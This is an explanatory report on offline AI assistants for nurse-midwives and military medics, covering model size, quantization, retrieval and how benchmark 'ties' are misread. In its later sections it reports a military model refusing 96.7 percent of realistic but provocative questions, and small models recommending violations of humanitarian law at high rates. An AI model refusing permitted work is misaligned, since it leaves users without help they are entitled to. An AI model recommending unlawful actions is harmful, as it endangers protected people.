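# Offline AI Assistants in Healthcare and Defence: Reliability, Validation and Oversight Without a Cloud Connection

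## What an offline AI assistant is and what the network normally provides

An offline AI assistant, or offline copilot, is an AI system that helps a person decide or act and runs entirely on local hardware, such as a phone, a laptop or a server in the building. Most are built on a language model. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run in data centres and receive every question over the internet, because their models need far more memory and computing power than a personal device has. People who lack a reliable connection, or are not allowed to use one, must either do without these services or run a smaller system locally.

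Many people in health care and defence work where the network is unreliable or unavailable. One example is a nurse-midwife with a phone in Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of Tanzania. Government maternity units there are often short of staff, and many nurses who deliver babies lack midwifery training to international standards. They can't rely on looking up long guidelines online, because the signal comes and goes and mobile data is expensive. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a research prototype for this setting, an Android app that answers clinical questions from guidelines on the device itself. Another example is a combat medic with a laptop, in a unit whose radio links are being jammed by an opponent. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that the company EdgeRunner AI built to answer military questions, including those about battlefield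 medicine, without the cloud.

### The parts

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine the result. Developers set them during training, which requires enormous datasets and a data centre. Running the finished model, known as inference, requires much less. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this difference as the technical basis of all local AI.

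Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, before counting the working memory that a conversation needs. Quantization means storing the parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits a smaller device. At 4 bits each, the same model would take about 35 GB by simple division, which is still more than an ordinary phone can hold. Phone assistants therefore start from a much smaller model and quantize it. The model in MAM-AI takes up 3.66 GB.

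An open-weight model has parameters that people can download, so they can run the model on their own machines. Both examples use open-weight models. MAM-AI uses Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and EdgeRunner AI further trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

The remaining large part is a store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant passages there and gives them to the model with the question. RAG matters more offline than online. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) point out in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* that replacing the documents and their search index is often the only practical way to keep a disconnected assistant current, because it doesn't require changing the model's parameters.

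### One question, from input to log

Suppose the nurse-midwife is giving magnesium sulfate to a woman with a hypertensive disorder of pregnancy and wants to know when to hold back the next dose. She types the question in English, the only language MAM-AI supports. A small second model, the embedding model, turns her words into a list of 768 numbers that represents their meaning. The app compares this list with those its developer computed beforehand for 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents, and picks the three closest matches. One of the stored passages, from a World Health Organization source, recommends withholding or delaying the drug if the patient takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, has no knee reflex, or has passed less than 30 mL of urine an hour over the past four hours. If the search works properly, that passage is among the three.

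The app then assembles a prompt from the passages, the question and a set of standing instructions, such as to write for a clinician and to give first-line management before recommending referral. The model processes the whole prompt and generates its answer token by token, with citations to the source passages, which she can open and compare with the answer.

Other designs order the steps differently. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nigerian maternal-health assistant whose model can answer directly or first call a search tool. The tool finds candidate passages by matching words, without an embedding model. Fixed rules check whether each candidate fits the question's topic, life stage, population, timing and country before the tool returns at most two passages.

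Such rules belong to the checking stage, which varies more between systems than any other. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis place one check before the model runs, a threshold that blocks an answer when even the best passage is too unlike the question. They place others after it, including a simple test that catches replies with citation marks but no text. Depending on the outcome, the user gets a full answer, an answer with a caveat, or an abstention, in which the system withholds an answer because its checks indicate too little support. For MAM-AI, Ren tested using search scores to decide when to drop the retrieved passages and let the model answer without them. No score proved reliable enough for that, so the model always receives the three closest passages, whether they fit or not, and the app relies more on the nurse-midwife's own reading of the cited passage.

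In the last step of the design that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose, the device locally logs the sources, the confidence signals and the decision to answer or abstain. The combat medic using the EdgeRunner software follows similar steps. The medic chooses a document, asks a question, reads an answer with links to the supporting passages, and can export the log, which is not sent anywhere automatically.

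### Why the connection is missing

An assistant may be offline because there is no coverage, because an attack or outage has cut the connection, or because someone has forbidden it to connect. Builders can make different assumptions in each case.

Many clinics normally lack network coverage. Okenla and colleagues cite the International Telecommunication Union's estimate that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. They also cite measurements by Nigeria's telecoms regulator that show a gap in mobile broadband between urban and rural areas even where a network exists, so a coverage map is a poor guide to whether a remote AI service will respond. The *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), from the global health organisation PATH, lists connectivity among the most significant barriers to such tools in poorer countries. It also reports a Harvard survey of more than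 800 clinicians in 90 countries, of whom over 90 percent used a smartphone for work and fewer than half had a workplace computer. This partly explains why clinical offline assistants tend to be phone apps. The connection in these places is not under attack, and a phone may well get a signal later, once it leaves the ward.

There is no such assurance when an opponent cuts the connection. Militaries use the abbreviation DDIL for network conditions that are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited (CSIS spells out the first D as "disconnected"). In Ukraine, according to the same article, both sides have jammed communications, often cutting off front-line units from their headquarters. A working link is also dangerous because its emissions help an enemy find and strike whoever is transmitting, so a medic's unit may keep its radios silent even when the network is up. FitzGerald and colleagues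 add that an attack could destroy the data centre itself. Civilian services face milder network disruption in disaster zones.

In the third situation, the network may work perfectly, but security or privacy rules restrict its use. Classified material must stay off public networks in peacetime as well as in war. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) judged several military applications feasible on Microsoft's commercial cloud, but had severe concerns about accessibility and operations security. In hospitals, the obstacle is patient privacy. Chen and colleagues note that clinical notes and imaging summaries fall under data-protection law and strict internal policies, so sending them to a remote model risks a breach. A hospital with an isolated network usually has mains power, room for a proper server and staff who can plan each update, which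 makes its technical problem easier than the medic's. However, it cannot send its logs to the developer, even though a connection is physically possible.

### Five connectivity regimes

In 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis proposed sorting deployments into five connectivity regimes, C0 to C4. The scale is not an established standard.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
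|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband link to the cloud | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | Locally, with cloud fallback | Frequent synchronization |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline, connects periodically | Locally | In scheduled synchronization windows |
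| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Locally | As signed files, over controlled channels or media |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Locally, with everything loaded in advance | By hand, with verification before activation |

Cloud fallback, in the C1 row, is the option to send a question to a remote, usually larger model or service when the local one fails or is not good enough. Offline assistants, as defined here, fall in rows C2 to C4. A C1 system resembles an offline assistant when its link fails and it switches to local operation.

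C0 and C1 can have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs, so the steps in the scheme do not measure bandwidth. C4, the air-gapped step, requires a person to carry every transfer across, so a site that receives data through a permanently installed one-way gateway belongs in C3.

The Nigerian assistant, which synchronizes when the phone reconnects, fits C2. So does MAM-AI on a phone that sometimes gets a signal. The medic's laptop could be in C2, C3 or C4, depending on whether it ever joins a network at base and how secret its contents are. The scale also omits the reason for the disconnection. A clinic phone with no coverage and a laptop jammed by an adversary can be in the same regime, so the regime alone is a poor guide to how long an outage will last.

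### Products in 2026

The healthcare products are mostly new phone apps. HelpMum Africa's Android assistant, described in a paper by Okenla and colleagues, is for pregnant women, new mothers, caregivers and community health workers. MAM-AI is for professionals and is still a prototype that has not been field-tested.

Military products run on laptops and desktop computers, though nearly all the information here comes from the vendors. In September 2025 EdgeRunner AI offered US Department of War users a free beta with agents for logistics, combat medicine and combat arms, some of which can run on consumer-grade laptops, according to its *EdgeRunner Announces New Military Agents in Public Beta* (2025). Intel's partner page *EdgeRunner ODIN* (July 2026) lists a version for "AI PCs" with a separate adapter, a small add-on to the model, for each military specialty. In November 2026 the computer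 maker HP announced a partnership with EdgeRunner AI, whose chief executive told Blaze News in *This futuristic tech company is militarizing the PC* (2026) that the software will come pre-installed on HP machines for the military, federal agencies and critical industries. In the same article, an HP executive was more reserved and spoke of identifying hardware configurations that can support such work.

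General-purpose phones now carry small language models too. Google's Gemini Nano runs inside Android on supported handsets. Apple Intelligence processes requests on the device when it can and sends more demanding ones to Apple's private cloud, which makes it a C1 product.

### What a connection supplies

A network connection can give an assistant access to six things: a stronger model, safety filters on the provider's servers, live monitoring, rapid correction, current knowledge and a remote expert. Not every connected product uses all six. When an assistant works offline, making up for the loss of one seldom makes up for the loss of another. For example, a larger server may let a hospital run a much better model, but it does not help the hospital monitor what the assistant tells nurses.

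The most visible loss offline is access to a stronger model. Small models usually perform worse than the best cloud models, as Chen and colleagues observe. A connected device can send a hard question to a cloud model, but an offline device can give only the local model's answer or none.

A cloud provider can also run safety filters, which get less attention. These are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the provider's own servers, where users cannot switch them off. On a phone, a filter uses memory that the assistant also needs, and a person with full control of the device can remove it. In the Nigerian assistant, the model's instructions contain the clinical safety rules, including one that warning signs in the question override whatever a retrieved passage recommends. This approach is sensible and uses few resources, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis rate instructions of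 this kind as securing a "behavioral tendency only".

Nigeria also has a connected system, CHEWA, which PATH describes. Community health workers call a toll-free line from a basic phone to put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, and the operators monitor the system live through dashboards and human review. The calls need no data connection, so weak coverage does not always require running the model on the device. However, the system depends on foreign cloud servers and donor money. The developer of an offline assistant has no such dashboard and learns of a bad answer when somebody retrieves the log or complains.

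When a cloud provider discovers a wrong dose, it can change the instructions, documents or model on its own servers, and the next user gets the corrected version. Each copy of MAM-AI carries its own guideline collection, so a correction has to reach every phone by download, cable or memory card. Until a phone receives the correction, the old dose stays in use there.

Even an assistant that makes no errors goes out of date. A connected system can search the web or query a live database when a user asks a question. Okenla and colleagues stress that a local package cannot fall back on such a search when its stored passages do not match the question well, and their reviewers left out some time-sensitive material because they had no way to keep it current. Vaccination schedules change over years, while the stock in a district pharmacy or the safe evacuation route for a casualty can change within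 an hour.

The remote expert is a person, such as an obstetrician at the referral hospital or a surgeon reached by radio. Calls to that person often use the same link the assistant would have used, so users tend to lose both together. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis argue that fluent, unsupported answers are most dangerous offline because users cannot cross-check them. They do not test this claim, and a nurse with a printed guideline or a well-trained medic has some means of checking. Still, the usual safe advice in an emergency is to get the patient to someone more qualified, and a medic cut off by jamming may have no way to call for evacuation.

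## How good are models small enough to run on the device?

How good a model can be depends first on the device it runs on. A phone with 6 GB of memory can run a model of about 4 billion (4B) parameters, a single consumer graphics card can hold one of 20B to 35B, and a hospital server can hold a larger one. Quantization can also reduce accuracy somewhat, and further training on medical or military material can improve it. Developers tend to change model size, quantization and training all at once, so a published score rarely shows how much each contributed. This section starts with MAM-AI, the app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, because its developer varied several of these factors separately.

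### MAM-AI and how its developer tested it

MAM-AI began as a prototype with eight guideline documents, and a team entered it in a Google competition. Ren enlarged the collection more than tenfold and replaced the language model, the embedding model and the standing instructions. The language model, quantized to 4 bits, takes about 3.3 GB of RAM. Android and the app need up to 2 GB more, so the device must have at least 6 GB. The guideline index adds only 275 MB of storage.

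On a high-end tablet, a full answer took a median of 43 seconds on the main processor, which the app uses by default, and 19 seconds on the graphics chip. Real use will probably be slower, because Ren took these timings with an older set of instructions that produced shorter answers. Ren also expects the cheaper phones common in the field to take about twice as long, but has not timed one.

The model's answers depended heavily on its instructions. With a plain prompt, it answered about a third of the test questions by advising the user to see a doctor, which is little help to a nurse treating the patient. Ren's rewritten instructions cut that share to 3 percent and doubled the amount of correct guidance in the answers.

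Most of the results below come from 312 primary-care cases from Kenya, written by nurses. Each case comes with a physician's list of the key facts a good answer should contain. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, measured the share of those facts each answer covered. It also rated each answer as safe, a minor concern, potentially harmful or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that following the answer would harm the patient. The harm rate is the share of answers rated potentially harmful or dangerous. Ren checked the judge against physicians' ratings on another set of answers, but no clinician has reviewed MAM-AI's answers, so all of MAM-AI's safety figures come from machine ratings.

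### Size

To isolate the effect of size, Ren gave the same instructions to Gemma 4 models of 2B, 4B, 26B and 33B, and to Alibaba's Qwen models from 28B to 397B. Ren turned off the retrieval step, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

The judge saw possible harm in 26% of answers from the 2B model, 16% from the 4B model that MAM-AI uses, and 6% to 9% from the 26B to 33B models, which need a workstation. Coverage of the key facts rose from 27% at 2B to about 47% at around 30B, then stopped improving. The 397B model did slightly worse than the best 30B-class models, possibly because it belongs to an older Qwen generation.

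A hospital with an isolated network could run a 30B model on its own server and get nearly all the benefit of size that this test could detect. The midwife has to use a 4B or 2B model, and which one depends largely on her phone's memory, since a phone with 4 GB can hold only the 2B model. A health ministry that buys the cheaper phones to save money is therefore also choosing the 2B model, with its harm rate of 0.26.

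### Quantization

The two smallest models in the size comparison ran at 4 bits per parameter and the larger ones at 8 or 16, so some of the larger models' apparent advantage could have come from heavier quantization harming the smaller ones. Ren therefore ran the 4B model at three precisions and changed nothing else.

| Precision of the 4B model | Share of key facts covered | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
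| 4 bits (as in the app) | 0.328 | 0.164 |
| 8 bits | 0.331 | 0.157 |
| 16 bits | 0.320 | 0.154 |

The 4-bit and 16-bit versions differ by about three harmful answers out of 312, while the 2B and 4B models differ by about thirty. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with physician-written marking criteria, the 16-bit version did slightly better (0.071 against 0.054), but both scores are low. For this model and this kind of question, quantization does very little damage, so a developer with spare memory would do better to use a larger model before using more bits.

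That may not hold for every model. In *WARBENCH*, a benchmark of military decision-making, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report "catastrophic performance degradation" at 4 bits. They tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The models recommended a course of action, which was scored against a rubric covering choice of target, use of resources, timing and preservation of forces.

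The tasks are very different, which may explain part of the disagreement. A nurse's question takes a sentence or two and mostly calls for remembered facts. A tactical scenario requires a model to weigh many details against one another, so small numerical errors may have more chances to change the outcome. This is a guess, and the models and the quantization method could matter just as much. The safest course is to test the exact quantized file that will go on the device, using the work it will do there.

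The device's arithmetic can also cause errors, even when the stored parameters are fine. On the tablet's graphics chip, which calculates at 16 bits by default, MAM-AI's model produced an endless string of asterisks once the prompt and answer together passed about 5,000 tokens. The same prompt worked on the main processor, which calculates at 32 bits. Ren capped the length at 4,096 tokens to avoid the problem. The failure happened on every run, so testing would catch it, but only with long prompts. Ren also warns that phones with other chips may not reproduce the tablet's results exactly.

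### Two models of the same size

Ren tested two candidate models for the phone, Gemma 4 E4B and the older Gemma 3n E4B. Both are Google models in the 4B class, and both ran at 4 bits. This time retrieval was on, as in the real app, although the retrieved passages did not improve answers on average. Ren tried each model with the plain prompt, with the rewritten instructions that the app now uses, and with a longer version that added the steps of a consultation.

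| Prompt | Key facts covered, Gemma 4 | Key facts covered, Gemma 3n | Flagged as dangerous, Gemma 4 | Flagged as dangerous, Gemma 3n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.139 | 0.297 | 0 of 312 | 4 of 312 |
| Rewritten (in the app) | 0.279 | 0.351 | 1 of 312 | 11 of 312 |
| Rewritten, with consultation steps | 0.338 | 0.389 | 0 of 312 | 15 of 312 |

Gemma 3n was the more helpful model under every prompt, but by this count it was also much more dangerous. In one answer, about an adult with repeated sexually transmitted infections and a positive syphilis test, it gave the dose of benzathine penicillin G as 250,000 units. The correct dose is 2.4 million units, so a nurse who trusted the answer would have given about a tenth of what the patient needed. The answer was specific and confident, so nothing in its wording would have warned her of the error.

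LLM judges make mistakes too, so Ren had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, check every flagged answer against the key facts and standard clinical references. Claude upheld all 4 flags on Gemma 3n's answers under the plain prompt, about 10 of the 11 under the app's prompt and about 7 of the 15 under the longest one. It classed the single flag on Gemma 4's answers as a false alarm because the answer described normal first aid for a choking child. The check could only reduce the count, because Claude did not see the answers that the first judge had passed, and any dangerous ones among them remain uncounted. Ren reports lacking the clinical expertise to confirm either model's verdicts.

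Another test offers some independent support for the choice of Gemma 4. Ren gave each model the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions and used different judges to look for claims that contradicted or went beyond those passages. Gemma 4 made such claims in 2.6 to 3.6 percent of its answers, depending on the prompt, and Gemma 3n in 6.3 to 6.7 percent. The 397B Qwen model ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 percent, so a small model can stay about as close to its sources as a very large one.

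A developer who relied on HealthBench would have wrongly picked Gemma 3n over Gemma 4. Under the app's prompt, Gemma 3n scored 0.110 and Gemma 4 scored 0.038. Gemma 3n scored higher because HealthBench mostly rewards completeness, and the penalties for bad advice hardly differed between the two. The longest prompt raised Gemma 3n's dangerous answers from 4 to 15, but the 397B Qwen model covered nearly twice as many key facts with it and gave no dangerous answers. Asking a model for more clinical detail seems safe only when it can give that detail correctly.

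### Larger local models on clinical tasks

Models that fit on a graphics card come much closer to the performance of cloud models. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with cloud models and with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model too large for most hospitals. The main test used 207 radiology case reports, all from 2025 so that the models would not have seen them in training. Each model read the patient's history and a written description of the scans, then chose a diagnosis from a list. It answered each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

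| Model | Memory | Correct diagnoses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | about 5 GB | 76.3% (70.1–81.6) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | about 16 GB | 80.2% (74.2–85.1) |
| gpt-oss-20b | fits a 16 GB card | 80.7% (74.8–85.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | fits an 80 GB card | 83.1% (77.4–87.6) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | about 20 GB | 84.1% (78.5–88.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | about 18 GB | 86.5% (81.1–90.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 386 GB | 81.6% (75.8–86.3) |
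| GPT-5-mini | cloud | 84.5% (79.0–88.8) |
| GPT-5.1 | cloud | 89.4% (84.4–92.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | cloud | 91.8% (87.2–94.8) |

Gemma 4 31B got 179 cases right and GPT-5.1 got 185. Accuracy rose with size within the Qwen family, as it did in Ren's tests, but not consistently across families, and Gemma 4 31B beat models several times larger. When the models were wrong, they had usually picked another plausible diagnosis from the list. Only Qwen3.5 9B and 27B gave answers that were off topic or invented, seven times each. An LLM judge sorted the errors into these types, and the researchers had not finished checking its classifications by hand.

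Eye medicine was harder. On 130 multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 77.7 percent, about level with GPT-5.1 at 76.9, while gpt-oss-20b scored 66.2. Every model did worse on managing patients than on diagnosing them, and gpt-oss-20b scored 60 percent on management and 80 percent on diagnosis. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use a laptop-sized model for treatment advice, which is what nurses and medics are most likely to ask for.

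The test conditions favoured the offline assistant. The models chose from a list that contained the right answer, after a radiologist had already interpreted the images. Although Munim and colleagues call the models "on-device", they ran the untuned ones through commercial hosting services, and the 4-bit memory figures in the table are calculated rather than measured. A hospital that quantizes a model to fit its own graphics card would therefore have to check that it is still as accurate.

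### What specialised training adds

Munim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 1,895 older cases from the same radiology archive. For each case, a larger model from the same family wrote out a line of reasoning for the smaller model to learn from. Qwen3.5 35B improved from 84.1 to 87.9 percent, or eight more cases out of 207. gpt-oss-20b gained more, from 80.7 to 86.5 percent, but its fine-tuned version took a vote among 13 separate lines of reasoning per case, while the original had three attempts. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts, which would also use more time and battery power on a disconnected laptop.

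It is also unclear how far the gain would carry over to other work. The fine-tuned Qwen model was the only one to solve two of the rare cases, and its training set contained cases similar to both. The researchers suspect that the models had mostly become more familiar with rare diseases rather than better at reasoning. That familiarity may be enough for a hospital whose patients resemble those in the archive.

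The main military example is EdgeRunner 20B, whose vendor published its results in October 2025. FitzGerald and colleagues, the vendor's researchers, built the training data from military documents and websites with a chain of language models. One summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from the summary and a section of the text, and another accepted, repaired or discarded the results, leaving 1.6 million records. The company then trained gpt-oss-20b on these records and quantised it back to the 4-bit format that OpenAI uses for most of the model, so the published scores include any loss from quantisation.

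The model suits a laptop because it uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. The company measured the untuned gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens a second on a MacBook Air and 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro. FitzGerald and colleagues assume an average answer of 2,625 tokens, including the model's reasoning. At those speeds, a medic would wait nearly two minutes for an answer on the Air and about half a minute on the Pro.

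### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

The company compared its model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest cloud models, on four sets of questions it had written for the test. It used software to help write the combat-arms, combat-medic and general military sets, which three US Army officers then vetted. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber set from scratch. Both models have adjustable reasoning effort, so the company ran each at low, medium and high.

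| Test set | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors relative to GPT-5's, medium effort | Company's verdict at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer | tie, tie, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber | 142 | 39% more | tie, tie, tie |
| General military | 5,000 | 5% fewer | loss, win, win |

This is impressive for a 20B model on a laptop, and the result on the general set is based on 5,000 questions. The combat-medic results are the weakest, and they matter most for this report. At high effort, EdgeRunner 20B did clearly worse than GPT-5 at the same setting (p = 0.002), making roughly 70 percent more errors. At medium effort it made 32 percent more errors, which the company counted as a tie because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

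Several features of the test make the comparison hard to interpret. The company publishes only relative errors, so an increase of 32 percent could mean going from 2 wrong answers in a hundred to fewer than 3, or from 25 to 33. It withholds the questions on national-security grounds, though it invites US military staff to audit them. The vetted sets came from an adapted version of the pipeline that had produced the training data. The company removed near-duplicates, but the questions may still resemble the training material in style, which would favour its own model. An LLM judge marked each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect, with no separate mark for danger, so a medic's assistant could lose as many points for leaving out a reporting step as for recommending a tenfold overdose.

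The sample question from the medic set is about how to prevent disease in a deployed unit according to an Army field manual. Questions like that test knowledge of doctrine, and the models had to answer them without looking anything up, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would help treat a casualty or work with EdgeRunner's document search. The results also omit the untuned gpt-oss-20b's scores on the four sets, so it is impossible to tell how much the 1.6 million training records helped.

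### Why a tie does not show equivalence

FitzGerald and colleagues write that, apart from the two losses, their model "matches or exceeds GPT-5 task performance with 95%+ statistical significance". This is a fair description of the wins but not of the ties, because the test they used cannot show that two models match.

In an ordinary significance test, a p-value of 0.082 means that if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. By convention, that is not rare enough to rule out equality, but it doesn't show that the models are equal. With only ten questions, almost any two models would count as tied by this standard. In the company's own results, a 5 percent difference counted as a win on the set of 5,000 questions, while a 27 percent difference on the set of 180 counted as a tie.

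For the medic set at medium effort, the published gap and p-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 to about 68 percent more, using the usual normal approximation. The true difference could be close to zero, but performance could also be seriously worse, and a commander who reads "tie" would not know about that risk.

Medical researchers have a standard method for showing that a cheaper or more convenient treatment is good enough, called a non-inferiority test. Before collecting any data, they fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept in exchange for the convenience. They then estimate the difference and its confidence interval, and claim non-inferiority only if even the bad end of the interval stays within the margin. If d is the local model's error rate minus the cloud model's, SE is the standard error of that difference and M is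 the margin, the condition is

d + 1.96 × SE < M.

This reverses the burden of proof. If the test is small or noisy, the standard error is large and the model fails, whereas in an ordinary test the same noise would make the models appear tied. On the medic set at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B would pass only if the margin allowed about 68 percent more errors, which few medical officers would accept.

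The margin is a clinical or military judgement, and the people who will bear the consequences should set it. They might accept a few more incomplete answers but no increase in dangerous doses. That would require a separate margin for each type of error and a judge that can tell them apart. They should also fix the model's settings before the test, since otherwise a vendor can test it at low, medium and high effort and advertise the best result.

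Suppose both models have a true error rate of 10 percent and the margin is 3 percentage points. By a conventional calculation, such a test then needs about 1,570 questions per model to have an 80 percent chance of success. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number by an amount that depends on how often they fail on the same ones. The medic set has 446 questions. The company asked each one twice, which evens out some of the randomness in the answers but adds no new medical content.

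The same caution applies to the clinical results. Munim and colleagues describe their fine-tuned Qwen model as closely rivalling GPT-5.1 and cite a p-value above 0.05, but with 207 cases, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about plus or minus five points. Ren's finding that quantization barely matters also rests on seeing no clear difference across 312 answers. It is more convincing than the military ties because the measured gaps are tiny, but it doesn't rule out a loss of a point or two. FitzGerald and colleagues checked in a similar way whether military training had damaged the model's general abilities, and found one significant loss in 18 comparisons, in school mathematics at low effort. On a set of school science questions at medium effort, the trained model made 28 percent more errors than the original, which also counted as a tie.

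### Results since GPT-5

The comparison used GPT-5, which dates from August 2025 and which OpenAI has since surpassed with newer models. Even a proper demonstration of parity with GPT-5 would therefore no longer show parity with the best model available. Local models have also improved, and the 2026 clinical results for Gemma 4 31B suggest that a vendor starting today would have a stronger base model to train. For a unit that cannot connect at all, whether the local model is good enough for the job may matter more than how far it trails the newest cloud model.

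Newer military tests have measured refusals, which the four question sets did not cover. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 percent of 221 questions that Army veterans had written to be realistic but likely to provoke a refusal. Because the veterans deliberately picked difficult cases, this figure does not estimate how often a medic would meet a refusal on an ordinary day.

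Li and colleagues examined the opposite problem, models that readily recommend unlawful actions. In their scenarios, small models meant for local devices recommended violations of international humanitarian law at rates approaching 70 percent, while the strongest closed models mostly complied. The scenarios centred on legal dilemmas such as human shields and protected sites, so the rate would be far lower for questions about supplies or vehicle repair. Violations fell when models wrote out their reasoning before making a recommendation, but on a MacBook Air at 23 tokens a second, every extra thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 43 seconds. More reasoning also doesn't always reduce errors, since EdgeRunner 20B's measured error on the combat-medic questions was lowest at low reasoning effort and highest at high effort.

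## Answering from stored documents and withholding unsupported answers

Small models leave out facts and sometimes get doses wrong. The evidence that giving them a trusted guideline to read from helps is weaker than one might expect, given that a model's limited knowledge should matter less when it only has to repeat what the guideline says. The developers of MAM-AI and of HelpMum's Nigerian app both compared answers with and without stored passages, and in neither case did the passages improve the average answer. Retrieval does let users check an answer against its source, and it gives the software a score that can help determine when to withhold an answer.

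### How offline retrieval works

Most of the work happens before the assistant goes offline. Software converts each guideline or manual to text, splits the text into passages and builds a search index. For MAM-AI, Ren split the text at headings rather than page breaks and attached the titles of the sections above each passage, so a passage on when to withhold a drug still shows which drug it means. Each passage also includes its source's name and a page number, which the app needs for its citations.

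When a question arrives, the software ranks the passages. MAM-AI ranks them by meaning, using the lists of numbers that its embedding model produces. If q is the list for the question and p the list for a passage, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where q · p multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The score is close to 1 when the embedding model treats the texts as similar in meaning, and close to 0 when it finds little in common.

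HelpMum's assistant matches words instead, using a standard formula called BM25 that ranks passages higher when they share rare words with the question. This saves the memory that a second model would need. However, two texts about pregnancy share many words even when they are about different problems, so HelpMum adds fixed rules to reject passages that don't fit. Other systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and puts the best passages first.

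The software then copies the top passages into the prompt. Adding more passages can make the answers worse. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a 3B model on a small computer, and it answered 45 percent of answerable questions correctly with one passage, 75 percent with three and 52 percent with five. Five passages included the right one no more often than three did, so the extra two probably just added irrelevant text that made the answers worse. They also raised the typical wait from 22 seconds to 36.

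### MAM-AI: better passages, same answers

Ren first tested MAM-AI's search on its own, with 3,185 clinical questions. An LLM judge graded the relevance of each retrieved passage from 0 to 6. About 78 percent of the passages scored 3 or more, meaning they contained something useful, compared with 48 percent for the earlier prototype's embedding model. The best cloud service's figure was only about 8 percentage points higher than MAM-AI's. For 70 percent of the questions, at least one of the three passages was complete and specific.

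The answers did not improve as much as the search did. On the Kenyan cases described in the previous section, with the app's current instructions, the 4B model covered 32.8 percent of the key facts without passages, 26.8 percent with passages from the old search and 27.9 percent with passages from the new one. The harm rate stayed at about 16 percent throughout. Retrieval hurt larger models more, lowering the HealthBench score by 0.01 for the 4B model and by 0.10 for the 33B model. Ren's explanation is that a large model can already give most of the answer without the passages, so they mainly interfere.

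Ren concludes that on-device retrieval is "essentially solved" and that the small model is the weak point. This seems to overrate the search. On the Kenyan cases, which are closer to what a nurse would ask, only about 40 percent of the retrieved passages counted as relevant, and their average grade was 2.13 out of 6. The pooled results of seven search methods included a relevant passage for 96.5 percent of the cases, so the guidelines usually did contain something useful.

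Still, better search alone probably won't fix the problem. The new embedding model raised the share of relevant passages on the Kenyan cases from 27 to 40 percent, but coverage of key facts rose only from 12.5 to 12.6 percent under the app's original instructions. Ren also trained two rerankers. They found many more relevant passages on the benchmark but no more on the Kenyan cases, so MAM-AI doesn't use one.

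The averages also hide large differences between individual questions. Ren asked about the same pregnant woman twice, once giving her condition as "severe nausea" and once as "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. For the plain wording, the search found a detailed section on treatment, and the answer named several suitable drugs and listed the tests to run. The medical term was more precise but led to a less useful answer. The search found a vaguer treatment passage, a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended an antiemetic (a drug against vomiting) without naming one.

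Ren found 16 questions for which two passages retrieved from the guidelines gave conflicting advice. One World Health Organization (WHO) document defines active labour as starting at a cervical dilation of 4 cm, and another at 5 cm. A field manual recommends repeating emergency contraceptive pills if the patient vomits within three hours of taking them, while WHO guidance gives two hours for the same kind of pill. A model can follow one source faithfully and still be wrong according to the other. Ren leaves clinicians to decide which source the app should prioritise.

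Ren keeps retrieval in the app mainly because it lets a nurse check a claim against its source page, and because a local protocol may contain a dose the model never learned. Both are good reasons, though the first depends on the nurse having time to open the page. The figures also need independent confirmation. Okenla and colleagues list the MAM-AI preprint as withdrawn and give no reason.

### The Nigerian study

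Okenla and colleagues at HelpMum Africa published their evaluation of its assistant in November 2026. The app's documents are question-and-answer pairs rather than guideline pages. HelpMum checked about 36,600 records from its own health chatbots against Nigerian and international guidance and kept 21,673 for the app.

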